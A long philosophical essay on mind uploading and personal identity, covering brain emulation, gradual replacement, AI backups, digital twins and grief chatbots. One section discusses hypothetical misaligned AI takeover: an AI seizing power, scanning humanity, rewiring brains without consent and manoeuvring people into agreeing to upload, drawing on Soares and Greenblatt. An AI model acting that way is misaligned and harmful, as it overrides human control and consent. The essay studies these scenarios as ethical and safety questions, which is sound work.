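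Omar has always wanted Ruth to live and be happy. Ines never met Ruth but wants there to be flourishing people, whoever they are. So Omar's care is de re and Ines's is de dicto. Both now hear that the emulation of Ruth's brain is in good spirits and has taken up chess. Ines seems to have got what she wanted, but whether Omar has depends on whether the emulation is Ruth.

As of 2026, nobody can scan a human brain and run an emulation of it on a computer. Neuroscientists mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in the 1980s, and in 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simplified computer model based on that diagram predicted which neurons help start feeding when the fly tastes sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has roughly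 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram leaves out much that an emulation would need, such as how each connection changes with experience.

### Whether anyone is there

To decide whether he would survive uploading (moving from a brain to a computer), Chalmers asks whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be him. Biological theories of consciousness hold that nothing nonbiological can be conscious, while functionalist theories hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever it is made of. Chalmers thinks the functionalists are closer to the truth. He says we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but no idea how neurons could be either.

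In his main argument, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing Ruth's neurons one at a time with silicon circuits that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. Throughout, she behaves as she would have without the operation and still says that she is conscious. Her consciousness must either vanish at some step, fade over many steps, or stay. If it vanishes, replacing a single neuron or part of a neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it fades, then at some stage Ruth might see in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to take seriously, so he concludes that her consciousness stays and that a complete emulation would be conscious too.

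This argument assumes that a circuit can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, and Chalmers accepts that no such circuit is possible if some of it cannot be computed. The argument also covers only exact functional duplicates. An emulation built from scans of frozen slices would be an approximation, and nobody knows how accurate it would have to be to be conscious. If it isn't conscious, Ines has no more reason to be pleased than Omar, since a process that feels nothing is hardly flourishing. From here on, we assume that the emulation is conscious.

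That still doesn't make it Ruth, since two distinct people can be exactly alike. Chalmers notes that if someone killed him, he would be dead even if a molecule-for-molecule twin lived on.

### Four verdicts on the emulation

The most direct answer to Omar comes from animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism of the species Homo sapiens (Olson, *To be human is to be animal*). The organism that was Ruth died thirty years ago. Other biological theorists tie a person's survival to her brain rather than the whole organism, but the technicians cut up Ruth's brain too. Uploading is supposed to move a person into a computer, but *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (Olson 2022) questions whether a mere transfer of information could literally do that. If a carpenter phones a colleague abroad with the exact measurements of a table, the table stays where it is.

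According to psychological theories, a person continues to exist as long as the right sort of psychological continuity holds, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character. The emulation remembers Ruth's childhood and still intends to finish her quarrel with the neighbours because of the state her brain was in when it was scanned. On this view the emulation is Ruth, provided that a scan counts as the right sort of cause. Some psychological theorists insist on the normal cause, a continuing brain, and would agree with Olson that the emulation is not Ruth.

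Those who accept the scan need not worry about the long delay. In Parfit's teletransporter, a Scanner on Earth sends the recording of the traveller by radio to a Replicator on Mars, and the signal takes some minutes to arrive. The traveller, too, exists only as data during those minutes, and it is hard to see why a gap of decades should be fatal if a gap of minutes is harmless. Chalmers also points out that the Replica has the traveller's physical organisation, including the flesh, whereas the emulation preserves only how the parts of the brain affect one another.

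Robert Nozick proposed that a person is identical with her closest continuer, the later thing that carries on from her most closely, as long as it is close enough. Nothing else carries on from Ruth, so on his view the emulation is Ruth if it is close enough.

Parfit thought that continuity and connectedness matter and that identity does not. He called the first two together "relation R". Connectedness means having direct links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch, and it comes in degrees. The emulation stands in relation R to Ruth. On his view, whether we call it Ruth makes no difference to anything worth wanting.

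On the biological view, Ruth died in the laboratory, so Omar's wish that his sister live was not fulfilled, and nothing done with the archive can change that. On the psychological and closest-continuer views, his wish is fulfilled once the emulation starts, but it is harder to say whether she was alive during the thirty years in storage. If the archive had burned down, she would have died on the day of the scan, so nobody could have told Omar during those years whether she was dead.

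Parfit's claim affects Omar differently because it is compatible with the biological view. Someone can believe both that Ruth died and that her death, followed by an emulation, was about as good as survival. Olson considers this possibility when he asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us to a computer. If it would, Omar's de re wish has still failed, but he has little reason to mind. Because he wished for Ruth herself, this will convince him only if he can bring himself to want what Parfit says is worth wanting.

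On all four views, a conscious being with Ruth's sense of humour is enjoying a game of chess. The views differ only on whether that being is the woman who died, which doesn't matter to Ines because her care is de dicto. She could still be disappointed, depending on what she means by "human". An emulation would satisfy her if she wants minds like ours, in whatever form, but not if she wants flourishing members of Homo sapiens. Olson's view of what we are gives her some reason to exclude emulations.

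### If the scan leaves Ruth alive

Suppose instead that the laboratory has a gentler scanner. Ruth goes home, and the emulation starts the same evening. Chalmers describes a case like this, with a "BioDave" who keeps his body and a "DigiDave" in the computer, when he sets out the argument that nobody survives an upload that destroys the brain. He doesn't endorse it, and he gives an argument for the opposite view as well. With Ruth in Dave's place the pessimist's argument runs:

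1. If the scan leaves Ruth's brain intact, the emulation is not Ruth.
2. If the emulation is not Ruth when her brain is intact, it is not Ruth when the scan destroys her brain.
3. So when the scan destroys her brain, the emulation is not Ruth.

Most people would accept the first premise. The woman who went home keeps Ruth's house and friends, and the natural explanation is that she is Ruth. The second premise is that what happens to a brain in one room cannot determine who is running on a computer in another.

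Nozick's theory rejects the second premise. While the woman at home is alive, she is the closest continuer, and the emulation can be the closest continuer only if she has died. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable, because it makes a person's survival depend on things outside her. For example, a clerk about to start the emulation could examine all the stored data and still not know whether it will be Ruth, because he would also need to know whether the woman at home is still alive.

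Someone could instead reject the first premise and say that the emulation is Ruth even while she is alive at home. But the woman at home has at least as good a claim to be Ruth. If both are Ruth, they are the same person, even though only one has a body. This is a problem for psychological theories, because both are psychologically continuous with the woman who was scanned. Their defenders usually add that continuity preserves identity only when it does not branch. Applied strictly, this rule implies that Ruth ceased to exist when the emulation started, even though the woman at home went on living as before. A psychological theorist who wants to avoid this needs some reason to favour the body, and then ends up close to Nozick's view.

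Chalmers thinks the best reply for an optimist about uploading is to treat the case as fission. In the fission case philosophers discuss, an operation puts the two halves of a patient's brain into two bodies, and each wakes up with the patient's memories. Parfit held that the patient is identical with neither but bears relation R to both. On this view, Ruth would survive, in the sense that matters, both at home and in the computer. Chalmers admits that this leaves an awkward question about whether the emulation has an equal right to the house.

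On nearly every theory, Omar still has his sister, since Ruth is at home and well. On the fission reply, he also has a second person to whom he owes what he owes Ruth. But suppose the scanner damages her heart, as in Parfit's Branch-Line Case, and she has only days left. The emulation will then be company for Omar, but on the biological view it does not remedy the loss of Ruth. Parfit would tell Ruth that dying with an emulation running is nearly as good as living on, though she may well object that she will still be dead within days.

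### Two emulations, and a scan that is out of date

An archive can sell the same scan twice. If the scan destroyed Ruth's brain and two emulations start at the same moment, one in Oslo and one in Lima, the biological view still implies that neither is Ruth. On the psychological view, the two are equally good candidates, so the rule against branching excludes both. Nozick's theory gives the same result, because neither continuer is closer than the other. Yet if the Lima machine had failed to start, the Oslo emulation would have been Ruth on both the psychological view and Nozick's theory.

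Omar has been telephoning the Oslo emulation every evening. On these views he has been talking to a stranger, but would have been talking to his sister, Ruth, if the Lima emulation had never run. Parfit took results like this as evidence that identity is not what we should care about. The Oslo emulation and the way it came from Ruth are the same whether or not there is one in Lima, so if its relation to Ruth would have been good enough without the Lima emulation, it is good enough now. This is a strong argument against caring about identity on a theory on which a second emulation can end it. It has much less force against Olson, who thinks the Oslo emulation would not have been Ruth even if it were the only one.

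Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, explores a different problem, raised by old scans, through two imagined neighbours, Shriya and Alaleh. Both are conscious AI persons with humanlike feelings and robot bodies, and each pays for a yearly backup. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made five months earlier. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course.

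Schwitzgebel asks whether Alaleh should mourn, and whether the lost months are part of a life that has ended or something more like amnesia. He then considers older backups, such as a ten-year-old one that brings a woman of thirty-five back as she was at twenty-five. If Shriya last made a backup at the age of five, the restored child has almost nothing in common with the adult and will probably grow into someone else, which looks much more like death. He concludes that if such beings ever exist, "death" and "same person" will be matters of degree, and people will need new concepts and customs for them.

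The comparison with amnesia offers limited comfort, because a woman who forgets five months has still lived through them, and the same brain continues afterward. The restored Shriya and the Shriya of July are separate continuations of the Shriya of March. Schwitzgebel gives the restored Shriya an argument that relies on this. The original committed crimes in July, and the new Shriya says that a different person did it. If someone had installed the backup in another body in March, nobody would blame that Shriya for what the other one did in July, and the actual case differs only in that the installation came later.

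If she is right, an old backup is another case of the surviving original, except that the second life begins after a pause. The same holds for a human being. Suppose the gentle scanner records Ruth in March, she dies in August, and the emulation starts thirty years later. A strict psychological theorist must say that Ruth's life branched in March. A follower of Nozick can say that she lived until August and then, because no closer continuer was left, resumed as the emulation with five months missing. Chalmers allows for this reading of delayed uploads, at least once the original body is gone. Parfit's view is the least strict, because connectedness comes in degrees. On his view, a five-month-old scan preserves most of what matters, while a scan from childhood preserves very little.

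| What happens to Ruth | Biological view | Psychological continuity without branching | Closest continuer | Parfit: does what matters continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scan destroys her brain; one emulation starts later | She is dead | She is the emulation | She is the emulation | Yes |
| She survives the scan; an emulation runs as well | She is the woman at home | Strictly, she is neither | She is the woman at home | Yes, in both |
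| The scan destroys her brain; two emulations start | She is dead | She is neither | She is neither, because they tie | Yes, in both |
| She dies five months after the scan; one emulation starts later | She is dead | Doubtful, since her life branched at the scan | She is the emulation, if five months is a small enough loss | Mostly |

Omar's wish that Ruth live is satisfied in only some of these cells, while Ines's wish is satisfied in all of them, as long as whoever is running is doing well and counts as human by her standards.

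Schwitzgebel's story applies only partly to human beings. The biological view is about creatures like us, so it doesn't cover Shriya, an AI person who was never an organism. Unlike a human brother, she has also grown up expecting to come back from a backup, much as the people in Mary Smith's community expect to walk into the machine. Schwitzgebel illustrates the contrast with a fire in which the rescuers can save either an ordinary couple or Shriya and Alaleh, who have backups from seven months ago. He thinks the rescuers should probably save the couple, but he worries that if everyone reasons this way, AI persons will never have fully equal rights.

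### One percent of a brain each month

Chalmers returns to slow replacement to argue for optimism. Suppose that every month surgeons replace one percent of Ruth's brain with an equivalent circuit. Call her Ruth₀ before the first operation and Ruthₙ after n months.

1. For every n below 100, Ruthₙ₊₁ is the same person as Ruthₙ.
2. If a is the same person as b, and b is the same person as c, then a is the same person as c.
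3. So Ruth₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is the same person as Ruth₀.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that some particular one percent carried Ruth's identity. Chalmers can then repeat the argument with smaller pieces, until losing one neuron amounts to death. Neurons die every day, so we might all be dying without noticing. An opponent can also say that survival comes in degrees and that the operations kill Ruth gradually. Chalmers answers that our brains already replace their matter over the years, and nobody thinks this is gradually killing us.

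A biological theorist can resist that comparison. A living brain replaces its atoms as the organism feeds and repairs itself, which is what staying alive consists of. If surgeons gradually replace the tissue with circuits, there is less organism and more prosthesis each month, until too little organism is left to be alive. Nobody may be able to say in which month the organism dies, but the exact time of many ordinary deaths is also unclear.

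Chalmers also has an argument that depends less on counting parts. If Ruth stays awake throughout, replacing one neuron will not interrupt her consciousness, so she has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, and he thinks the original person therefore survives. If she survives replacement over years, she should also survive it over hours, and it is then hard to see why she would not survive it over minutes or seconds. The limit of this process is replacing the whole brain at once, which she would then survive too.

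Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages help preserve identity. When shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, identity passes from each partly renewed ship to the next. A second ship built from scratch to the same plan is arguably a different ship. Chalmers isn't sure how much this tells us about people, because we may simply decide what to call the same ship, while whether a person survives seems to be a deeper question.

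His instincts favour optimism, but he has enough doubt that he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival and certain that it is the safest kind. He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, the belief that the process kills them will seem faintly ridiculous. He may be right about what Omar would believe, but this doesn't show that Omar's belief would be true, and Omar's wish was for Ruth to live, not for himself to feel sure that she had.

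Unlike gradual replacement, Ruth's case has no intermediate stages linking the brain to the emulation, and nothing is conscious during her thirty years in the archive. Anyone who accepts instant replacement because the stream of consciousness is unbroken can't accept this case for the same reason. Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia also interrupt the stream, but the same brain persists through them.

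Chalmers compares reviving a frozen brain that has not been sliced to waking a patient from a long coma. He also imagines technicians uploading a preserved brain several times with better and better scanners, then reviving the brain itself. An optimist would see several continuations of one person, while a pessimist would say that only the revived patient is the original. People can already pay to have their brains preserved at low temperature, though nobody knows whether enough information survives. Chalmers therefore thinks that their views about uploading may properly affect the instructions they leave. If Ruth shares Olson's view, she should tell the laboratory not to slice her brain.

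### How philosophers divide

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, describes a survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, though not everyone answered every question. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that they leaned as follows.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, with new matter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |
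| Mind uploading, with a digital emulation replacing the brain | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |

In the PhilPapers survey, 44 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 19 percent towards a biological view, and 15 percent towards a further-fact view, on which identity is something beyond physical or psychological continuity. Although the psychological view is the most popular, twice as many philosophers call uploading death as call it survival. Doubts about consciousness may partly explain this, since someone who thinks an emulation would feel nothing will call uploading death whatever her theory of identity. When asked which groups have at least some conscious members, only 39 percent leaned towards including future AI systems.

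In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, reported by Chalmers, views on teletransportation differed sharply by theory of personal identity. Among those who held a psychological view, 67 percent said that teletransportation was survival and 22 percent that it was death. Among biological theorists, the figures were 12 and 70 percent. None of these questions involved a long delay, a second copy or an old scan, so a philosopher who answered "survival" may have been thinking of the simplest case.

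### Stored after an AI takeover

People who worry about AI have been arguing about the same case on a larger scale. Suppose a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, seizes power and scans everybody before using the Earth's matter for other purposes. They disagree about whether the AI would have killed the people it scanned.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI with no concern for humanity would destroy it for resources. In the discussion underneath, he agrees that the AI could plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but in every plausible future he sees for humanity, something he counts "pretty squarely" as death comes first. He points out that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers, without adding that death may not be the end.

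In an exchange with Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, Soares also wrote that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. He thinks most of them would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and kept a backup to run later, whether the backup ended up in an alien zoo or had a lovely future. The exchange half persuaded him that leaving this possibility out could mislead people. He considered adding a footnote to say that "everyone dies" does not rule out someone later running a simulation of them, though he didn't find this much of a comfort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shares his pessimism, sometimes mentions the prospect of being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later. He thinks this covers most of the relevant hopes and fears.

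Soares's evidence comes from people he happens to have met, but the PhilPapers figures support the same conclusion, at least for philosophers. If he is right about how people use the word, "you will die" is a fair warning, because listeners will take it to be about their bodies. But what most people would call death is a poor guide to whether Ruth survives, since most people once thought that a stopped heart was the end of a person.

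In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He does not count an upload as death if the person agrees to it. He counts an upload made without consent as death only insofar as the person would not be fine with it on reflection, whether because of the upload itself or because of what happens afterwards. He also counts as death some changes that leave the body alive, such as rewiring people's brains without their informed consent so that they approve of the AI.

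Some commenters on Greenblatt's notes thought he was too optimistic that an AI would keep people physically alive. One argued that a stored copy has more "option value" for the AI, because the AI could later trade it to the widest range of buyers. Some buyers might want living humans, and the AI could rebuild bodies for them, while others might want an untouched specimen. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources, and that an AI that cared about them at all would probably care what they wanted.

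In this argument, the AI decides what to do with the scans. For Omar, each option it keeps open is another way for Ruth not to come back. It may run her twice, alter her to suit a buyer, or never run her. Another commenter objected that a paused upload is effectively dead unless somebody has a reason to start it. Greenblatt agreed about copies that never run, but thought that running some would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. The objection also applies to Ines, because she wants people to be flourishing and nobody is flourishing in an archive of eight billion stored scans.

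Reviving a frozen brain is different from running a scan of one, although these discussions tend to treat them together. One commenter on Soares's essay gave odds that a misaligned AI would kill nearly everyone, not counting cases in which it freezes people's brains and revives them later. A biological theorist who thinks that people go where their brains go can agree that those people survive, because the same brain wakes up, but she cannot apply this reasoning to a scan.

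### What consent can settle

Consent makes a great difference to whether the AI wrongs Ruth, but it is much less clear how it could affect whether she survives. Suppose she agrees to the scan because she expects to wake up in the computer. If Olson is right about what we are, she has unknowingly agreed to her own death. Now suppose she refuses because she has read Olson, and the AI scans her anyway. If Olson is wrong, the AI has seriously wronged her, but she has survived.

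Greenblatt asks what people would say on reflection, not only at once, which removes objections based on simple ignorance. But philosophers have reflected on the question for decades and still disagree, so there is little reason to expect everybody else to converge. If the answer varies from person to person, the AI could do exactly the same thing to Ruth and her neighbour and kill only Ruth. That is absurd as an account of who exists afterwards, but sensible as a way of counting how many people suffer something they would consider as bad as death. Greenblatt seems to want such a count, since he counts rewired brains on the same principle. He concedes that the matter is messy and says that his totals hardly depend on it.

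One commenter doubted whether the consent would be worth much even for that purpose. An AI could manoeuvre people into choosing between dying, living poorly in a shelter and living splendidly as an upload. Most would choose the upload, which the commenter considered ambiguous consent at best. Another commenter thought many religious people would rather die an ordinary death, hoping their souls will go on, than be traded to aliens and kept in a zoo. Under Greenblatt's definition, uploading these people counts as death unless reflection would change their minds about the soul.

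Consent could affect identity itself only if a person's attitudes helped to determine who she is. Somebody who thinks, with Schwitzgebel, that our concepts don't settle such cases might welcome this idea. If there is no fact about whether the emulation is Ruth, it may be reasonable to let her decide what to call it, much as she decides who inherits her house. Her decision would then establish how everybody should treat the emulation, but it could hardly establish what Omar should feel if he wanted his sister to live and there is no fact about whether she has.

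Approval after the event is weaker still. Suppose the AI scans Ruth against her will, and a month later the emulation says that she was wrong to object and is glad to be alive. The emulation remembers objecting, and to the emulation it feels as if Ruth has changed her mind. It would feel the same if Ruth had died in the scanner and someone new had woken up with her memories, so Omar cannot tell from the emulation's gratitude which of the two has happened.

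## A person rebuilt from records

Most people die without anyone scanning their brains. Suppose Ruth dies this way, and her brother Omar has only thirty years of her messages, some voice recordings, a few hundred photographs and a diary she gave up at nineteen. A company might offer to turn these into a chatbot that writes the way Ruth did, a model that predicts how she would have answered a question, or a whole mind designed to fit everything anyone knows about her. Advertisements tend to blur these together, but evidence that a company can make one is often poor evidence that it can make another.

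### An imitation, a prediction and a mind

To make the chatbot, the company starts with a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It then trains the model further on Ruth's messages, so that the model is more likely to use her turns of phrase. Campbell, Liu and Nyholm call this kind of chatbot a "thanabot" in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* (2025). The chatbot can repeat facts from the messages and produce sentences that Ruth never wrote but might have.

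Imitations built from a person's records can be very good. A team that included Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) reports that even experts found it hard to tell the model's answers from Dennett's, and that people who were not philosophers did no better than chance. The team had agreed that the model would not outlive Dennett, and few people would say they killed anyone when they deleted it after his death.

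A predictive model doesn't have to sound like Ruth, as long as its answers match hers. It may also need less material. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* distinguishes duplicates built for one task from those meant to recreate a person within a relationship. A scholar's papers may be enough to imitate her academic prose, but a duplicate meant for her brother would need private letters, jokes and voice messages. If Ruth were unconscious in hospital, a model that predicted which treatments she would accept could help Omar do what she wanted. That would serve his de re care well, because the patient would be Ruth herself and the model would replace only his guesswork about her wishes.

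Chalmers uses the term "reconstructive uploading" for rebuilding a whole mind from records such as medical data, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's testimony. The aim is something close to a working duplicate of the original brain. Nobody can do this now. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might come fairly close, because human brains vary only within certain limits and even sparse records would rule out many possibilities.

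### How many minds fit the records

Counting bits shows roughly how much the records could narrow down which brain was Ruth's, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If her records come to R bits, she could have left at most 2^R different sets of records. If it takes B bits to pick out one brain from all possible brains, there are 2^B possible brains. When B is larger than R, each set of records must match at least 2^(B−R) brains on average.

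The table uses round figures, most of them chosen to favour the company.

| What we count | Assumptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Ruth wrote | 10 million words, 10 bits per word | 10⁸ |
| Everything she said aloud | 16,000 words a day for 60 years, 10 bits per word | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| Her genome | 3 billion letters, 2 bits per letter | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Her brain's connections, listed one by one | 86 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 36 bits per connection | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
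| The same connections, described very economically | 1 bit per connection | 9 × 10¹³ |

Ten bits a word is generous, because much of any English sentence is predictable from what came before. Hardly anyone has all their speech recorded, and most of Ruth's genome is the same as anyone else's. In the brain, identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, but listing every connection this way would use more bits than necessary, since neurons connect in regular patterns and often to their neighbours. The last row therefore includes only one bit for each connection and nothing for its strength.

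Even so, R is about 10¹⁰ and B about 9 × 10¹³. Subtracting R from B hardly changes B, and the number of brains that fit the records has more than 25 trillion digits.

This is a count of wiring diagrams, but two brains with slightly different wiring might have minds that nobody, including their owners, could tell apart. If only one bit in every 9,000 made a difference to the mind, the records would contain about as many bits as they had to determine. Nobody knows the real proportion. The records could also be much larger. A camera that followed Ruth through every waking hour for sixty years, at a million bits a second, would collect about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the economical description of her brain. Most of those bits would describe her surroundings, but we could no longer show that the records were too small just by counting bits.

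A more modest calculation avoids these difficulties. Suppose the records omit just a hundred yes-or-no facts about Ruth's mind, and nobody could infer them from what the records do contain. These might include whether she had privately forgiven her father, or whether she remembered falling into a pond at nine, which she never mentioned. If these facts are independent of one another, 2¹⁰⁰ possible minds, or about 10³⁰, fit every record but differ in ways that would have mattered to her. A cleverer AI could not work out which of them was Ruth's, because the records don't contain the information it would need.

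### How closely models predict particular people

Predicting someone's answers takes far less information than rebuilding that person. A questionnaire with sixty questions and five possible answers to each allows about 10⁴² answer sheets, but specifying one takes only 140 bits. A model could fill in Ruth's sheet perfectly and still leave almost everything else about her unknown.

Park (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, describes the best-known attempt. An AI interviewer spoke with more than a thousand Americans for two hours each, and the researchers gave the transcripts to language models, which then answered surveys and took part in experiments in each person's place. The participants answered again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports 1,052 participants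 and a headline result of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

That figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If a woman gives the same answer as before on 80 percent of the questions and her simulation matches her on 68 percent, the simulation scores 68/80, or 85 percent. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored about 70 percent on the same measure, so what the two-hour interview revealed about the individual added about 15 points. Park's team has since extended its analyses to Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and the older scores may understate what is now possible.

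Later studies collected more about each person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contains answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions each, with 88 questions held back to test the models. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic digital twins reached 71.7 percent accuracy, or about 88 percent of the accuracy people achieved when they answered again, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested. But the scoring is lenient on numerical questions because it measures error as a share of the whole scale, so a model that always chose the middle could never be off by more than half the scale.

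Correlation is a better test of whether a model can tell people apart, because a model that gave the same average answer for everyone would show none. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an overall correlation of 0.46 between people's answers and their twins' on one set of questions. Squaring that gives 0.21, so the twins' answers accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. The twins clearly picked up something about the individuals, but they missed most of what distinguished one person from another on those questions.

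All these people answered questions for the purpose, which the dead usually have not done. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the dead because it tested models on people's Facebook posts. The models were given the posts and asked to complete a sixty-item personality questionnaire as the people who wrote them. Their answers were not consistently better than answers produced without the posts, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. Predictions were better for people near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, the models often stayed close to the average, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. This is unfortunate for Omar, who presumably misses the ways Ruth differed from other people. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

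Even the good scores measure something narrow. *Identity from the Outside* points out that Park's study compared recorded answers and did not test whether a simulation could satisfy people who knew the original well, or keep satisfying them over a long time. A simulation could match a man's answers to every survey question, and his sister might still know within a minute that she wasn't talking to him.

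### A portrait that might wake up

The chatbot, the predictions and the rebuilt mind would all be about Ruth because of where they came from, as with Kaplan's portraits. A chatbot trained on her messages is a likeness of Ruth even if it sounds more like her cousin. But even a faithful portrait isn't its sitter, so the causal link that makes the chatbot a likeness of Ruth cannot by itself make it Ruth.

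Chalmers thinks a full reconstruction might be different because a brain scan is also a record. If an emulation started thirty years after Ruth's brain was scanned can be Ruth, then being rebuilt from a record after a delay doesn't rule out survival, and he thinks much the same options are open for other kinds of records. He asks whether a working duplicate of Einstein, built from what Einstein left behind, would be Einstein. A pessimist will say it is at best a copy, while an optimist will say it is Einstein, as if he had woken from a long coma.

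Unlike a portrait, a reconstruction of Einstein would have beliefs, intentions and apparent memories, many of them because Einstein had them. This could satisfy a psychological theory of identity, if the theory accepts records as the right sort of cause, but not a biological one.

Chalmers's argument begins with a nearly complete duplicate, but ordinary records do not contain enough information to make one, so the builder has to invent whatever they leave out. The AI might give the new Ruth a memory of falling into a pond because many children do. Even if Ruth did fall into a pond, her fall played no part in producing the memory, so it is no more a memory of her fall than a stranger's memory of falling into a pond would be. Other memories would come from the wrong person. If the only record of Ruth's quarrel with Omar is his account, the new Ruth will remember the quarrel as he does, and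 she may agree with him about it more than he expects.

The builder could also make two Ruths who both fit all the records, one who has forgiven their father and one who has not. Unlike two emulations run from one scan, they would differ from the start. At most one of them matches the Ruth who died, and neither they nor Omar could find out which. A follower of Parfit can say that each preserves some of what matters, in proportion to how much of her mind derives from Ruth's. That seems right if Parfit is right about what matters, but the proportion may be small for a woman who left only messages and a teenage diary.

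Chalmers also doubts that our successors would want to rebuild everyone who ever lived. He jokes that his own plan is to write about uploading, hoping that someone will reconstruct him to prove him wrong.

### Talking to the chatbot

People can already buy the chatbot, and most of the ethical debate is about it. Campbell and colleagues ask whether Omar's relationship with it could continue his relationship with Ruth. They argue that a relationship cannot pass from one person to another, even when nobody notices the change. In the film *Swan Song*, a dying man, Cameron, secretly lets a clone with all his memories take his place at home. In Campbell and colleagues' version, Cameron is then cured and lives on in isolation, which makes it hard to claim that he has become the clone. His wife Poppy notices nothing, but in their view she has begun a new relationship with a man she had never met.

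They support this with an example about identical twins. A mother believes that one twin died at birth and brings the other home. A week later, someone secretly swaps the baby for the twin she thought was dead. It would be odd to say that her relationship with the first baby continues with the second. She has been separated from one daughter and has started to get to know the other.

Campbell and colleagues give two arguments that the chatbot is not Ruth. The first is that companies often build such a chatbot while the person is still alive, when it clearly cannot be her, and it would be mysterious if the same program became her when she died. A follower of Nozick would not find that mysterious. Their second argument, which is better, is that the program has no physical continuity with Ruth, and they see little reason to think that a language model has beliefs or memories with any real content,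 so it has no psychological continuity with her either. This argument applies to today's chatbots but would not apply to the conscious mind that Chalmers discusses.

So they think Omar's de re wish to go on sharing his life with Ruth must fail. But many people feel that a bond with the dead continues, and they maintain it by visiting a grave or telling stories. Campbell and colleagues allow that a chatbot could help in the same way. It would then support care about Ruth herself, as a photograph can, without replacing her. This role suits a chatbot that presents itself as a representation of Ruth better than one that claims to be her.

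Omar might instead want the company of anyone like Ruth. Campbell and colleagues think the chatbot serves even this de dicto wish badly, because people also want a friend to understand and care about them. They compare the chatbot to a friend who behaves perfectly but feels nothing. When asked what it has been doing, the chatbot may say it spent the afternoon baking muffins, though it has been doing nothing. They concede that someone whose human relationships are poor might be no worse off with a chatbot.

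### Missing her less

In *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, Buben (2025) worries about a user who knows the chatbot isn't the dead person. He distinguishes recollection, which keeps us aware of what we have lost, from replacement, which fills the dead person's place so that we miss her less. Omar might use the chatbot to remember how Ruth talked, or because he needs someone to be proud of him when he gets a promotion, as Ruth used to be. Buben thinks the second use treats her as a resource. He cites Patrick Stokes in support, who thinks that anyone content with such a substitute loves "whoever or whatever turns up to fulfil certain roles".

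Buben and Stokes think that recollection serves de re care, and that replacement serves a de dicto wish at the expense of de re care. Critics reply that replacement is unlikely. Nora Freya Lindemann finds it implausible that she could forget her mother was dead. Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler think users knowingly engage in make-believe and notice that the chatbot has no life of its own to share with them. Buben answers that replacement doesn't require deception, since a man can know that a program is not his sister and still use it to avoid missing her.

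That reply succeeds against Lindemann, but it doesn't show that Omar does anything wrong. Like the owners of the cloned dog, he may have loved Ruth in particular and also want somebody to tell his news to. Buben himself objects to remarriage only when it comes with unseemly haste.

If the chatbot ended Omar's grief, that would suggest he had not cared about Ruth in particular, but this sign may become harder to interpret. Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, hold that in grieving, people partly discover and partly decide what they have lost. If most bereaved people used chatbots, they might come to understand the loss differently, and would then judge the chatbots by standards the chatbots had helped to form. If Omar said in that future that he had lost very little, it might be because he never cared about Ruth in particular,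 or because he had learned to grieve in a world where people expect the conversations to continue.

### What Ruth might have wanted from it

Ruth may have had her own reasons, apart from Omar's wishes, for leaving a duplicate. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) identify three aims people have in wanting a longer life: to go on having experiences, to leave a mark on the world, and to look after particular people and relationships. They remain neutral on whether a duplicate could extend the person, but they think it would most likely fail at the first aim and could partly achieve the other two.

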